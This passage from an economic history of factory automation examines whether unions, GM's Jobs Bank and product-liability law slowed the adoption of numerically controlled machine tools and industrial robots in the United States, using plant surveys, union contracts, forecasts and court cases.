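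The most direct test of the control motive is Lewis's McGill University doctoral thesis, *Technology and Management*. Lewis interviewed production managers at 60 engineering and metalworking firms in Quebec and Ontario about why they had bought each numerically controlled tool. The managers gave overwhelmingly technical reasons, such as tight tolerances, hard-to-cut metals and complicated shapes. They hardly ever mentioned skilled workers' cost or resistance to management. Lewis found no clear trend toward less skilled operators, and disputes over the machines were rare. Most concerned the right of older workers to stay on conventional machines, and the parties settled most of them without major disruption.

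Lewis concluded that these firms had no counterpart to the class conflict Noble described in the United States. The interviews are good evidence against the idea that managers generally bought the machines to weaken labor, but weaker evidence about the original choice of technology, because numerical control had by then been on sale for more than two decades and record-playback was no longer an option for these firms. Managers may also prefer to give an interviewer a technical reason. Research on skills is also divided. Boustan and colleagues cite one study in which machine shops that adopted the new tools replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders, and another in which plants with the tools required more skill from newly hired operators.

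Lewis's interviews also suggest that adoption was delayed for reasons unrelated to unions. Early buyers had little reliable information about performance, toolmakers promised too much, and the first designs had flaws that appeared only in use. Small firms had less time and money to find out which machine would suit them. Lewis describes most firms as cautious buyers and argues that economists had underestimated how long it takes to learn to use such a machine.

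### Comparing union and non-union plants

Around 1990 several researchers tested whether unions had slowed the spread of these machines, including Taymaz (1991) in *The Impact of Trade Unions on the Diffusion of Technology*. Earlier work gave reasons to expect either answer. According to Kelley and Brooks, some economists had argued that a union pushes managers to remove inefficient practices and buy labor-saving machines, while others had found that companies with several plants invested less in the unionized ones.

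Keefe (1991), in *Do Unions Influence the Diffusion of Technology?*, used a 1983 wage survey of the American nonelectrical machinery industry that recorded whether each plant had a union and which of seven advanced manufacturing technologies it used. Union plants were more likely to use these technologies, but once Keefe accounted for plant size and whether the plant ran more than one shift, he found no direct union effect on any of the seven.

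Shift work matters because a machine's interest cost is the same whether it runs for eight hours a day or sixteen. A machine that replaces one $30,000-a-year worker per shift saves $30,000 a year on one shift and $60,000 on two, for little more than the same cost. Larger plants can also keep an expensive machine busy more easily. Unions were more common in large plants that ran more than one shift, so without Keefe's adjustments they would appear to have sped up automation.

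Lintner, Pokorny and colleagues (1987) reached a similar result in Britain, where unions were stronger. In *Trade Unions and Technological Change in the U.K. Mechanical Engineering Industry*, they found that unions had no significant effect on the adoption of CNC or computer-aided design. They interviewed people at 101 establishments in 1983 and early 1984 and received 54 usable replies to a shorter questionnaire. An establishment's size and the kind of product it made were the main influences on whether it had adopted CNC, while size mattered most for computer-aided design.

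Kelley and Brooks's survey provides the most detail. It found that 57% of American metalworking plants had no programmable machine tool. Its statistical model covers the 761 plants with complete answers and relates the chance of having at least one such tool to 13 plant characteristics. The union coefficient was −0.22 with a standard error of 0.32, not significantly different from zero. The coefficient on the logarithm of the hourly wage was 1.078 with a standard error of 0.310, so doubling the wage roughly doubled the odds of adoption.

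Unions could also have encouraged adoption by raising wages. If a union raised machinists' pay by 15%, Kelley and Brooks's estimate implies that the pay increase would raise the odds of adoption by about 16%, offsetting two thirds of the negative union coefficient. The remaining coefficient, about −0.07, equals a delay of roughly four months if adoption follows a logistic curve that takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 90%. However, Kelley and Brooks warned that part of the link between wages and adoption may exist because plants paid more once the new machines required more skill. If so, higher wages offset less of the delay.

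Company size and outside contacts had much larger effects than unions did. For a typical plant in a company with fewer than 20 employees, the estimated chance of having a programmable tool was at most about 40%, compared with about 96% in a company with more than 10,000. For the smallest companies, the chance was 18% if managers learned about new tools only from brochures and trade newsletters, and 65% if they also went to trade meetings, dealt directly with equipment sellers and received technical help from customers.

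Most plants without programmable tools expected too slow a payback, and these plants as a group also appear to have made little effort to buy the tools. Fewer than a third had considered one between 1982 and 1986, and 18% planned to buy one in the following two years. They spent less than a third as much per worker on new equipment of any kind as plants that used the tools. Only an eighth of the plants in the statistical model had a union. Even if every union plant had gone without programmable tools solely because of its union, that would explain less than a quarter of the plants without them. This limit applies to the number of plants, not the number of machines, and unions were concentrated in large plants, which owned far more machines.

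### What the plant comparisons could have missed

None of these studies proves that unions had no effect. Kelley and Brooks had only about 95 union plants in their model. With a standard error of 0.32, they had a four-in-five chance of detecting a union effect only if the true coefficient was at least 0.90 in either direction. On the same 20-year curve, that is a delay of about four years. To detect a one-year delay equally reliably, they would have needed about 17 times as many plants in total, or nearly 13,000. The British sample was much smaller, so it was probably even less likely to reveal a short delay.

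Controlling for other characteristics can also remove part of a union's influence from the estimate. If a contract made night work expensive, for example, a plant might run one shift instead of two and find the machine unprofitable. Keefe's comparison would count this as an effect of shift work, not of the union, because he tested only for a direct union effect.

Kelley and Brooks asked only whether a plant had at least one programmable machine, so their results would not show the effect of a union that accepted the first machine and resisted the next ten. They also could not tell from their data whether a company had bought a machine for a non-union plant instead of a union one. That choice would make the union plant look slow to adopt the machine, even though it had spread through the industry just as quickly.

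A contract may also change how many people work at a machine without changing whether the firm buys it. Suppose a numerically controlled lathe costs $40,000 a year and does the work of three hand-operated lathes, whose machinists each earn $30,000. If one operator can run two of the new lathes, the firm saves $75,000 a year in wages on each. If the contract requires a machinist at every lathe, it saves $60,000. The firm buys the lathe either way, so a survey of adoption would show no difference, even though the union has kept twice as many jobs on the new lathes. The rule affects the purchase only while the lathe costs between $60,000 and $75,000 a year, which lasts about two years if the cost falls by 10% a year.

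Willman (1986), cited by Dowrick and Spencer, collected evidence that union attitudes differ between countries and affect how fast new technology spreads. Comparisons of plants within one country and industry cannot show the effect of these national differences, because the plants share the same labor laws and traditions.

### What happened to union jobs

In the early 1970s, 45% of workers in the metal industries belonged to a union. Boustan and colleagues used surveys of workers from 1973 to 2007 to compare union and non-union employment in the seven industries as the machines spread. When an industry's exposure to CNC rose by ten percentage points, about the gap between aircraft and motor vehicles in 1990, non-union employment fell by about 15%, while union employment did not change.

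The contrast is less certain than it looks because the estimate for union jobs is compatible with anything from a 15% fall, the same as for non-union jobs, to an 18% rise. If the two estimates were independent, the difference between them would be about one and a half standard errors, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data also cover only seven industries, and the analysis treats each industry in each year as a separate observation. This probably understates the uncertainty, since conditions in an industry carry over from one year to the next. However, non-union jobs fell more than union jobs in every variation of the analysis.

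The paper's findings have changed between versions, and the numbers above come from the June 2024 revision. In the October 2022 version, total employment rose in more exposed industries, and union jobs grew. In the 2024 revision, total employment fell slightly, though the drop was not statistically significant, and union jobs held steady. The latest version, accepted by the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, is Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2025). It covers 1970 to 2007 and again concludes that production jobs declined but union members were shielded from the loss.

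Union jobs could have held up because union plants bought the machines more slowly, or because they bought them just as quickly but kept their workers. The exposure measure is based on foreign exports and the tools each industry used in 1958, so it is the same for union and non-union plants in an industry and cannot separate these explanations. Boustan and colleagues think job protection is the likelier one. They point to the Treaty of Detroit, the 1950 contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers, after which industrial unions commonly accepted technical change in exchange for job protection and other benefits. Studies of robots in Germany and Japan, where worker protections are stronger, also found smaller job losses than in the United States.

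The plant comparisons fit this explanation because they showed no clear difference in adoption. In 1984, for example, General Motors was preparing to re-equip its plant in Linden, New Jersey, with CNC tools. The union accepted the new equipment and bargained instead for guaranteed jobs and buyouts, which are payments to workers who agree to leave. These terms made the change more expensive but did not forbid any machine. The company's agreement to pay for buyouts also suggests that it did not expect ordinary turnover to reduce the workforce fast enough.

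## Robots in American car plants, 1961 to 2009

General Motors (GM) installed the first industrial robot in 1961 and remained one of the largest buyers for decades. Its production workers belonged to the United Auto Workers (UAW), which generally accepted new machines and bargained over pay and job security, as it did with the machine tools at Linden. The evidence on robots in car plants comes more from union contracts and from forecasts made in the early 1980s than from plant surveys. The forecasts can be compared with the robots American factories had bought by 1990.

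### The first robots

*The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) traces the design of the Unimate robot to the inventor George Devol, who developed a general-purpose arm with a playback memory in 1954 and received a patent in 1961. Unimation sold the robot, and GM put the first one to work at a New Jersey plant, where it lifted hot metal castings out of a machine.

Early robots repeated a fixed set of movements. To program a welding robot, a technician guided the arm to each weld, and the controller stored the positions. A conveyor then brought every car body to exactly the same place, and the arm moved its welding gun to each stored position in turn. The robot could not see or feel, so it failed if a part arrived out of place. Assembly work was much harder for these robots, but spot welding suited them because car bodies came in few varieties and assembly lines could already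 position them precisely.

Robots spread slowly at first. Ayres and Miller put the number in the United States at about 200 in 1970 and between 3,200 and 4,000 at the end of 1980, growth of roughly 30% a year from a small base. GM had only 302 in 1980.

The robot itself accounted for less than half the cost of installing one. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983), a study for the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organization, reproduces estimates by the engineers William Tanner and William Adolfson. Installing a single robot to load and unload a machine cost $125,000, including $55,000 for the robot. A line of twelve welding robots cost $2.5 million, including $850,000 for the robots. The rest was the cost of conveyors, fixtures to hold the parts, controls, programming and lost production during start-up.

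These other costs also slow the fall in the total price. If robots become 10% cheaper in a year and nothing else does, the welding line becomes only 3.4% cheaper. At that rate, the delay formula implies that a rule adding 10% to the cost postpones the purchase by nearly three years. If the whole system became 10% cheaper each year, the delay would be about eleven months.

### The contracts before 1984

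The UAW accepted new machines in principle in its five-year 1950 contract with GM. The company's president, Charles Wilson, praised the union's "complete acceptance of technological progress" in a speech quoted in *GM Contract and Unemployment* (Coben 1950). Wilson said that without a clear understanding on this point, GM would not have dared to promise yearly increases in real wages. According to MotorCities, a heritage organization, the contract also provided pensions, and GM agreed to pay half of the workers' hospital and medical insurance.

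The union probably gave up little by accepting machines, because it had never opposed them. Coben, who wrote for the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, argued that GM's real gain was five years without demands for a shorter working week, which was the union's main way of spreading the remaining work among more people. The 2023 GM contract (UAW, 2023) still includes a "Statement on Technological Progress."

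Like the dockworkers' raises, the yearly pay increases gave the employer a reason to automate sooner. If a machine initially costs twice as much a year as it saves in wages, and its cost falls by 10% a year, the company buys it after 6.6 years with flat pay but after 5.1 years with 3% annual raises.

Ayres and Miller reviewed contracts from four unions and found that by 1981 the UAW had also won advance notice of new technology, joint committees to discuss each change, and retraining. Under some of its agreements, if a robot replaced a union member, the robot's operator had to be a union member too. Car workers received 26 extra paid days off over three years, which spread the work and made each hour of labor more expensive. None of these terms let the union veto robots, and the notice and committees could delay a robot only for as long as the discussions lasted.

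### The Jobs Bank

In 1984 GM and the UAW created the Job Opportunity Bank-Security program, known as the Jobs Bank, to win the union's support for robots and other automation, according to AP's *After two decades, jobs bank on notice*. GM would retrain displaced workers, transfer them to other plants or give them general work at their own plant. The general work also benefited GM because it fell outside the usual job classifications, which managers wanted to loosen, according to *Schools Out Forever*, a training-magazine article. GM set aside $1 billion for six years, enough for about 4,000 workers at a time at some $42,000 each a year.

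Milne-Tyte (2009) reports in *GM ends its jobs bank program* that the jobs bank covered jobs lost for almost any reason except falling car sales. When GM closed its Fort Street plant in Detroit in 1988, for example, it placed workers in the program instead of laying them off, according to a federal court opinion by Judge Feikens. The bank therefore included many workers who had not lost their jobs to robots.

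By the 2000s, a laid-off GM worker received unemployment benefits and a company supplement for 48 weeks, then entered the jobs bank. Workers in the bank could stay home for 85% of base pay or report to the plant or union hall for full pay, and they could remain in it indefinitely. At its peak the GM bank held 7,000 to 8,000 people, according to AP. In 2005 GM, Ford, Chrysler and the parts maker Delphi together had about 10,000 people in their banks, the Sun Journal reported, at a yearly cost of roughly $130,000 each in wages and benefits, or $1.3 billion in total.

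The jobs bank ended during the financial crisis. The government required its end as a condition of $17.4 billion in rescue loans to GM and Chrysler, according to Workforce's *uaw agrees to drop jobs bank at general motors* (2009). On February 2, 2009, GM moved its last 1,600 participants from nearly full pay to benefits worth about 72% of their wages.

### Whether the Jobs Bank made robots more expensive

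The Jobs Bank reduced the wages GM could save by using a robot, though it did not forbid robots or raise their price. Suppose the $125,000 robot replaces one worker on each of two shifts, and each worker costs $42,000 a year. Leaving aside upkeep, the robot pays for itself in a year and a half. If both workers spend a year in the bank at full pay, GM saves nothing that year, and the robot takes two and a half years to pay for itself. Each further year in the bank adds another year.

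How long the workers stayed depended on whether GM had other jobs for them. Ayres and Miller doubted that ordinary turnover could absorb workers displaced by robots, because they believed that only 1% to 3% of metalworkers left their workplaces each year for reasons other than layoffs. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics series they used measured departures per month, and they appear to have read the figures as annual. The 1.5 per 100 they list for motor vehicles is about 18 per 100 a year. Their table also shows only 4.5 layoffs per 100 car workers in 1980, far too few for a full year of deep recession in the industry.

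Long-serving workers left at a much lower rate than average, but if GM's workforce had been stable, even 3% turnover a year would have opened enough jobs for the workers displaced by robots. GM planned to add at most 2,000 robots a year, or 4,000 displaced workers at two per robot. A workforce of 300,000 with 3% turnover would have had 9,000 openings a year, so the Jobs Bank would have cost GM almost nothing per robot.

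GM, however, eliminated 250,000 jobs between the late 1970s and 1999, when its UAW contract covered 143,000 workers, according to *United Auto Workers reaches deal with General Motors* (White, 1999), an article on a socialist website. If all 250,000 were union jobs, the union workforce shrank by about 5% a year, which would have eliminated most of the openings that turnover created. A robot installed in a shrinking plant could therefore put two more workers in the jobs bank.

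The program therefore raised GM's costs slightly when the company needed workers and heavily when it had too many. Laying off a worker already in the jobs bank saved GM at most 15% of base pay, so managers had little reason to replace people with machines until enough of the surplus workers had left.

GM's contribution to the jobs bank was capped at $2.1 billion over four years, according to a Detroit News report that a blog reposted as *flashback to october 2005 detroit news* (2008). Reaching the cap could have limited the cost of each additional robot, as the fixed fund did on the West Coast docks. But the bank held about 3,500 people in 2005, who at $130,000 each would have cost $1.8 billion over four years, so GM still paid for every additional person. The 1999 contract offered more relief because, according to White, it let GM cut its workforce to 80% of an agreed level before it had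 to replace every job lost.

### What forecasters expected by 1990

Ayres and Miller, of Carnegie Mellon University, asked companies what share of the work in various occupations robots could take over, received 16 responses, and extended the results to all of manufacturing. They concluded that the robots of 1981 could eventually replace about 1 million factory operatives, and that robots with simple sight and touch could replace 3 million of the 8 million then employed. They expected this to take at least twenty years and thought robots could conceivably replace almost all operatives by 2025, but American factories still employ millions of production workers.

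Hunt and Hunt objected that such figures show only what is theoretically possible, with no definite date. They first forecast robot sales by industry and use, then estimated how many jobs those robots would replace. They expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990, which would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, with about a quarter of those jobs in the car industry. They expected robots to do the work of 15% to 20% of the industry's welders and 27% to 37% of its painters.

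Hunt and Hunt collected more optimistic forecasts from the Robot Institute of America (the industry's trade association), the investment analysts Paul Aron and Laura Conigliaro, Unimation president Joseph Engelberger, and a panel run by the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers. The panel questioned up to 60 experts in repeated rounds, and as many as 90% of them worked for companies that used robots.

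| Forecast | Robots in the United States in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| Aron | 94,000 to 95,000 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 |
| Michigan expert panel | 150,000 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 |
| Estimate from actual sales | about 40,000 |

The last row is a rough calculation from sales figures in the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*. Shipments of American-made robots fell 33% between 1984 and 1989, from $225.5 million to $150.6 million. Much of this was business lost to foreign makers, since imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. Imports made up at least 62.7% of the American market in 1989. This implies total purchases of about $290 million that year, compared with at most $314 million in 1984. Aron and Conigliaro had both expected a market of about $2 billion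 by 1990.

If American companies spent $300 million a year on robots from 1983 to 1990, at the 1981 average price of about $71,000, they bought nearly 34,000. Adding the 7,000 or so that Hunt and Hunt counted at the end of 1982 gives about 40,000 by the end of 1990. The total could be somewhat larger, because purchases were probably higher in the mid-1980s, before car makers cut their orders. It could also be smaller, because the calculation doesn't subtract robots that companies scrapped.

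Robots did not spread slowly compared with other machines. Their number grew from 7,000 to 40,000 in eight years, or about 25% a year. Hunt and Hunt calculated that the number of digital computers in the United States grew 26% a year from 1961 to 1979, and the number of numerically controlled machine tools about 15% a year from 1965 to 1981. They cited these figures as a warning against exaggerated forecasts, yet their own forecast required growth of 30% to 40% a year.

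By their ratio of about two jobs per robot, 40,000 robots would have replaced about 80,000 jobs across the economy. That is less than a third of the jobs that GM alone eliminated by 1999, so most of GM's cuts must have had other causes, such as lost sales, outsourcing and more efficient plants.

### Why robots fell short of the forecasts

A weak economy cannot explain the shortfall. The American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1983 to 1990, faster than the 3.5% assumed in Hunt and Hunt's high forecast, yet the number of robots ended up below their low forecast, which assumed 2%. But demand from car makers mattered later in the decade. The Commerce Department reports that as car makers' orders fell after 1986, the robot makers that depended on them most invested less.

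Technical limits were more important. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), a study for Congress that also recorded the death of a Michigan worker struck by a robot arm in 1979, found that robots were well established only in spot welding, spray painting and some materials handling. Programming was cumbersome, and machines from different makers lacked standard ways to communicate. GM had planned for 5,000 of the 14,000 robots it expected to have in 1990 to do assembly work, which most robots could not yet do reliably at a reasonable cost.

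Linking robots together also made stoppages more frequent. Ayres and Miller list a mean time between failures of 400 hours for the robots on sale in 1980. A line of 50 such robots that stopped whenever one failed would stop about once every eight hours. The Office of Technology Assessment described a car plant where an automated system linked the machines in series, so one failure quickly affected other areas. On one robot welding line there, supervisors were leaving at a rate of 150% a year. One general foreman called it "the hardest 3 years of my life."

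The same study concluded that the available technology was adequate for most near-term uses, but that companies had adopted little of it. Its chapter *Programmable Automation Industries* attributes this to a mismatch between what was on sale and what buyers were willing and able to use. Managers had trouble justifying the investment because the usual methods of evaluating it favored a quick payback and left out the long-term value of flexibility. Ayres and Miller's survey of 38 robot users and potential users found that both groups ranked lower labor costs as their main motive, and that financial analysts often dismissed gains in quality or flexibility as "nebulous." But the Office of Technology Assessment also heard of executives who demanded automation before anyone had identified a use for it.

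The Commerce Department also listed a historical "anti-automation bias" among unions as one reason American companies installed robots more slowly than some foreign competitors, but it did not measure the effect. Other reasons it gave were an abundance of workers who cost less than robots, old machinery that did not work well with robots, and early American robots that were too complicated.

The car industry was the main buyer of robots although it was more heavily unionized than other durable-goods industries, which suggests that unions were not the main obstacle to automation. In 1980 unions represented 86% of production workers who operated motor vehicle equipment and 47% of operatives in other durable-goods industries, according to Ayres and Miller. High wages and a large amount of repetitive welding explain much of the car industry's demand for robots, so the comparison does not prove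 that the union had no effect, but it shows that a strong union with a technology agreement did not keep robots out.

Work rules could still have made robots less useful once installed. The Office of Technology Assessment expected managers to ask for more freedom to move workers between tasks, and thought non-union plants might adapt faster. It also expected unions to give up work rules in exchange for job security, which is roughly what happened at the GM plant in Fremont, California.

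### Hamtramck and Fremont

In 1985 GM opened an assembly plant at Hamtramck, in the Detroit area, with about 260 robots. Some sprayed paint on one another or damaged the cars, and the plant was still building cars at about half the planned rate months after it opened. If each robot failed once every 400 hours, one would have failed in the plant about every hour and a half. The UAW had not prevented GM from installing the robots, and a different labor contract would not have corrected their painting errors.

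GM closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. The plant reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, a joint venture between GM and Toyota that Toyota managed. Most of the workers came from the old plant, and the UAW represented them again. Their new contract replaced dozens of job classifications with four and promised to avoid layoffs except in a severe crisis. John Krafcik, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked at the plant as an engineer, later calculated that it needed about 19 hours of labor to assemble a car, compared with 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and 16 at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan.

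Fremont achieved this with much less automation than Hamtramck, so a large part of GM's productivity gap came from how it organized work. Better organization also weakened the case for robots, because they had less labor to save in a plant that needed fewer hours for each car. The result suggests that job security did not prevent a UAW plant from working efficiently.

Fremont became productive only after it had dropped most of its work rules, so its success does not show that such rules were harmless elsewhere. The local union accepted the change after its members had been out of work for two years. Workers at a plant that was still open might have demanded more in return.

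These cases suggest that the union contracts caused at most a short delay, at least nationally. Even if they caused the entire gap between the roughly 40,000 robots of 1990 and the low end of Hunt and Hunt's forecast, American companies would have closed it in a little over two years at their average rate of purchases, about 4,200 a year. The true delay was probably shorter, because technical problems account for much of the gap and Hunt and Hunt had already allowed for the job protections in GM's 1982 contract. However, a forecast is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the contracts, and the delay for an individual robot could have been longer at a shrinking GM plant with a full Jobs Bank.

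## Injury lawsuits and insurance costs for machine and robot makers, 1963 to the 1990s

Injury law could raise the price of machines for any American plant, unionized or not. From 1963, courts held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and injured factory workers increasingly sued the companies that built their machines. Machine-tool builders complained for three decades that the suits were crippling them. If they were right, buyers may have paid more for new machines and delayed buying them.

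### How machine builders became liable

William Greenman owned a Shopsmith, a home power tool that worked as a saw, drill and lathe. He was using it as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck his forehead. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable, even without proof that it had been careless. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American law, adopted a similar rule, and most states followed within about fifteen years.

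Suits over factory machines were usually about design. A punch press that crushed a hand had often worked as its builder intended, so the court had to decide whether the press should have had a guard. Builders argued that guards were the employer's job, because one press makes many different parts and no single guard suits them all. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that defense in *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), a suit by a young press operator who had lost part of his hand. In *Micallef v. Miehle* (1976), New York's highest court abandoned its rule that a builder was not liable for an obvious danger. The plaintiff had reached toward a running printing press to remove a speck from the plate, a common practice in the trade.

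Stanley Levy, a New York lawyer, explained the new rules of strict liability to engineers in a 1976 article reproduced in the Nevada Senate Judiciary Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (1977). A disclaimer did not protect the builder. Misuse was a defense only if the builder could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a worker's carelessness was a defense only if the worker had knowingly accepted the danger. A builder could therefore lose a suit by a worker who had ignored the manual to save time, if other workers predictably did the same. Many states later let juries reduce an award in proportion to the worker's own fault.

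Workers' compensation law generally barred injured workers from suing their employers, which led some to sue the machine's builder instead. *Testimony of Thomas L. Bantle* (Bantle, 1999), a statement to Congress for the consumer group Public Citizen, cites a California study of workers with permanent disabilities. Their benefits covered slightly less than 40% of their losses over five years and paid nothing for pain or disfigurement. A successful suit against the builder could make up the difference.

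Employers also gained from these suits. When a worker won money from a builder, the employer or its insurer could generally take back the benefits it had paid, sometimes even if the employer had helped cause the accident by removing a guard.

### Suits over old machines

Machine tools last for decades and change hands several times, and in most states a worker could sue the original builder no matter how old the machine was. The House Judiciary Committee's *Workplace Goods Job Growth and Competitiveness Act of 2005* (2006) is the record of a hearing on a bill to end such suits after 12 years. In it, James Mack of the Association for Manufacturing Technology (AMT), the builders' trade association, said that four fifths of the industry's lawsuits involved old machines, many of which their owners had altered.

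At the same hearing, a lawyer for the builder Giddings & Lewis described a suit over a milling machine made in 1966 to a design from the 1930s. An experienced operator had nearly lost a hand while changing a part in a way that the manual prohibited. The company had sold about 9,000 of these machines without a previous claim. It spent $410,000 on its defense and then settled for about $700,000 because it feared what a jury would award for such an injury. The case cost about $123 for each machine sold, which the company could not recover from the original buyers.

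A company could be sued over machines it had never made. The president of SMS Group, a Michigan lathe builder with about 100 workers, told a 1999 Senate Commerce Committee hearing that the company had defended 23 suits in 20 years (*Challenges Confronting the Machine Tool Industry*, 2002). All 23 involved machines that were more than 18 years old and made by a company whose assets SMS had bought. The suits cost SMS $6.5 million, of which only $2.5 million went to claimants.

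The industry's survey of 2005 claims showed a similar pattern. For every 100 claims, builders and their insurers paid $10.4 million, of which $5.1 million went to legal fees and other defense costs. Employers and their insurers recovered $2.3 million, and the injured workers received $3 million before paying their own lawyers.

These figures show that the system was a costly way to compensate workers, but not that their claims lacked merit. Bantle describes a steelworker whose leg was trapped for 45 minutes in a 34-year-old tin-finishing machine. The steelworker had eleven operations before the trial and won $2.1 million. Bantle also argues that without the threat of a suit, a builder that knew an old model was dangerous and still in use would have less reason to warn the owners.

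### The insurance scares of the 1970s and 1980s

Rising insurance costs made the problem a national issue. According to a newspaper report in the Nevada committee's record, the average product liability premium for a machine-tool builder rose from $10,000 in 1970 to $71,000 in 1976. That was a nearly fivefold increase after inflation. The federal government set up the Interagency Task Force on Product Liability in 1976 to investigate. Its contractors surveyed 350 businesses and reviewed about 3,000 insurance files.

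The task force found premium increases of 100% to 500%, and sometimes more than 1,000%, but its draft report that December concluded that there was no nationwide crisis. Insurance made up less than 1% of the price of most products, though nearly 3% in some branches of industrial machinery. Fewer than one business in a thousand had serious trouble finding or affording coverage. An insurance broker told a Senate committee that premiums for small firms might well be excessive, because insurers did not take the time to analyze each firm's risks.

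Even the 3% figure implies only a short delay for buyers. If builders passed on the whole cost and the yearly cost of a machine was falling 10% a year, the formula ln(1 + k)/g gives a delay of a little over three months. If the yearly cost was falling only 2% a year, as it may have been for numerically controlled lathes in the 1970s, the delay would be about a year and a half. The true delay was probably shorter, because hand-operated machines carried liability costs too. They put a worker's hands closer to the cutter, so lawsuits may have raised their cost as much as that of automated machines.

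A wider shortage of liability insurance followed from 1984 to 1986. Premiums rose sharply for businesses, towns and professionals, and some could not buy coverage at any price. Connolly (1994), in *Insurance*, explains that new and complicated products are especially exposed in such a shortage because they have no accident record. An insurer sets a car owner's premium from records of millions of crashes, but the premium for a new machine depends on the underwriter's judgment. Connolly blames the courts for much of the uncertainty, because they could hold a company liable even when it had followed the government standards of the time.

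The law professor George Priest also attributed the shortage mainly to the expansion of liability. Others attributed it to insurers' own pricing. Insurers had charged low premiums in the early 1980s, when they could invest the money at high interest rates, and then had to raise them as rates fell and claims came due. The timing fits this second explanation better, because liability law had been expanding for two decades but the shortage lasted only about three years. Bantle, citing the industry's own survey, reports that machine-tool builders' premiums began falling in 1987 and fell by 31% in 1998 alone. However, many states limited damages or narrowed liability in 1986 and 1987, which may have helped lower premiums.

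The insurance shortage could have blocked some sales while it lasted, for example if a factory refused to buy from an uninsured builder. But a factory that waited for its preferred builder to get coverage would have lost at most three years, and it could usually buy a similar machine from another company sooner.

### Time limits on suits

Builders wanted statutes of repose, which bar suits a fixed number of years after a product is sold. An ordinary statute of limitations starts at the injury, so it doesn't protect the builder of a 40-year-old press that injures someone today. Dworkin, in *Product Liability of the 1980s*, attributes the spread of statutes of repose to rising premiums, growing numbers of suits and lobbying by interest groups.

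By 2006 twelve states had a fixed time limit, ranging from six years in North Carolina to fifteen in Texas and Iowa, according to the manufacturers' testimony to the House committee. Several other states based the limit on the product's "useful life," which the two sides had to argue about in each case. Courts in other states struck the laws down. The New Hampshire Supreme Court, for example, rejected a 12-year limit because it could end a person's right to sue before that person could reasonably discover the harm.

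A state law limiting injury claims did little for builders located in that state. Courts usually applied the law of the state where the injury happened, and Mack said that insurers set premiums nationally, so a builder in North Carolina paid the same rates as one in New Jersey. Comparing builders' premiums across states would therefore miss most of the effect of these laws.

The builders therefore wanted a national limit. AMT estimated in 2006 that a 12-year limit would eliminate 84% of its members' claims and 62% of their costs. For years, Congress considered bills covering workplace machinery but did not enact one.

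### Whether liability hurt American builders

The United States was the world's largest machine-tool producer at the start of the 1980s, but by the end of the decade it made less than half as much as Japan or Germany, according to *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry* (Finegold, Brendley and colleagues, 1994). American builders blamed liability for part of this decline. The Commerce Department's *Industry Assessment* also describes open-ended liability for old machines as a burden on American builders, and notes that most of their European and Japanese competitors had a ten-year limit.

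That limit applied only to suits in the competitors' home countries. A Japanese builder that sold a lathe in Ohio faced Ohio law. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter's *Repose statute not extended by product refurbishment* (2020), a worker injured in 2014 sued the Japanese-owned builder Mazak in Indiana over a machine it had delivered in 2003. Mazak benefited from Indiana's ten-year limit as an American builder would have. The state's supreme court ruled that repairing or refurbishing a machine after its sale does not restart the ten-year period.

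Foreign builders did have one advantage, because few of the old machines in American factories were theirs. Imports supplied only about 10% of American purchases until the mid-1970s, according to *Adaptation to Change in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry* (Alexander, 1990), so nearly all the machines that were 15 years old in the 1980s were American. This advantage shrank as the imported machines aged. The import share was 25% by 1981, and machines imported that year were 25 years old when the builders testified in 2006.

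Liability for old machines also affects prices differently from liability for new ones. A builder owes the same damages for a press it sold in 1950 whether it sells one new press this year or a hundred. If it adds those damages to the price of its new machines, buyers can turn to a competitor without that liability, so most of the cost comes out of the builder's profit. However, insurers commonly charge premiums as a percentage of sales, and that part of the cost does raise the price of each new machine.

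In 2006 Mack put the median builder's total product liability cost at 0.6% of sales, about half of it insurance premiums. If builders passed all of this on to buyers, and machine costs were falling by 10% a year, it would delay purchases by about three weeks. The cost was more serious for the builders, whose median profit after tax was 1.9% of sales in 2004. It also varied among them. Suits cost SMS Group $6.5 million over 20 years, an annual average equal to 1.6% of its 1999 sales, and insurance cost it another 0.5%. In 1996 a jury awarded $7.5 million against Mattison Technologies over a machine built in 1948, and according to Mack the verdict bankrupted the company.

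Liability costs were far too small to explain the price differences between American and foreign machines. West, Fravel and colleagues (1983) surveyed producers, importers and purchasers for the US International Trade Commission's *Competitive Assessment of the U.S. Metalworking Machine Tool Industry*. In 1982, the average American numerically controlled lathe sold for $92,714 more than the average imported one. If liability made up 3% of the price, it would account for that gap only if an American lathe cost more than $3 million. Part of the gap arose because Japanese builders concentrated on standard lathes, while American builders were stronger in specialized ones.

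The purchasers in the survey also said that foreign builders delivered sooner and made standard machines that were better designed and needed less maintenance. West and colleagues attribute the American decline to these differences, the recession, exchange rates and the difficulty of raising capital. American builders used 76% of their capacity in 1979 and 36% at the end of 1982. Liability is not among the main findings in the study's summary.

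In a study for the research organization RAND, Alexander found that Japanese companies had reorganized around standard, computer-controlled machines a decade or more before American companies did. American demand for machine tools was also shrinking, as manufacturers replaced metal parts with plastics and electronics. Machine tools made up 15–20% of spending on equipment in the 1960s and 10–15% in the 1980s. Industry leaders named overall demand, the value of the dollar and interest rates as their most important problems. Alexander was still puzzled by how weakly American builders had responded, so liability may have played some part.

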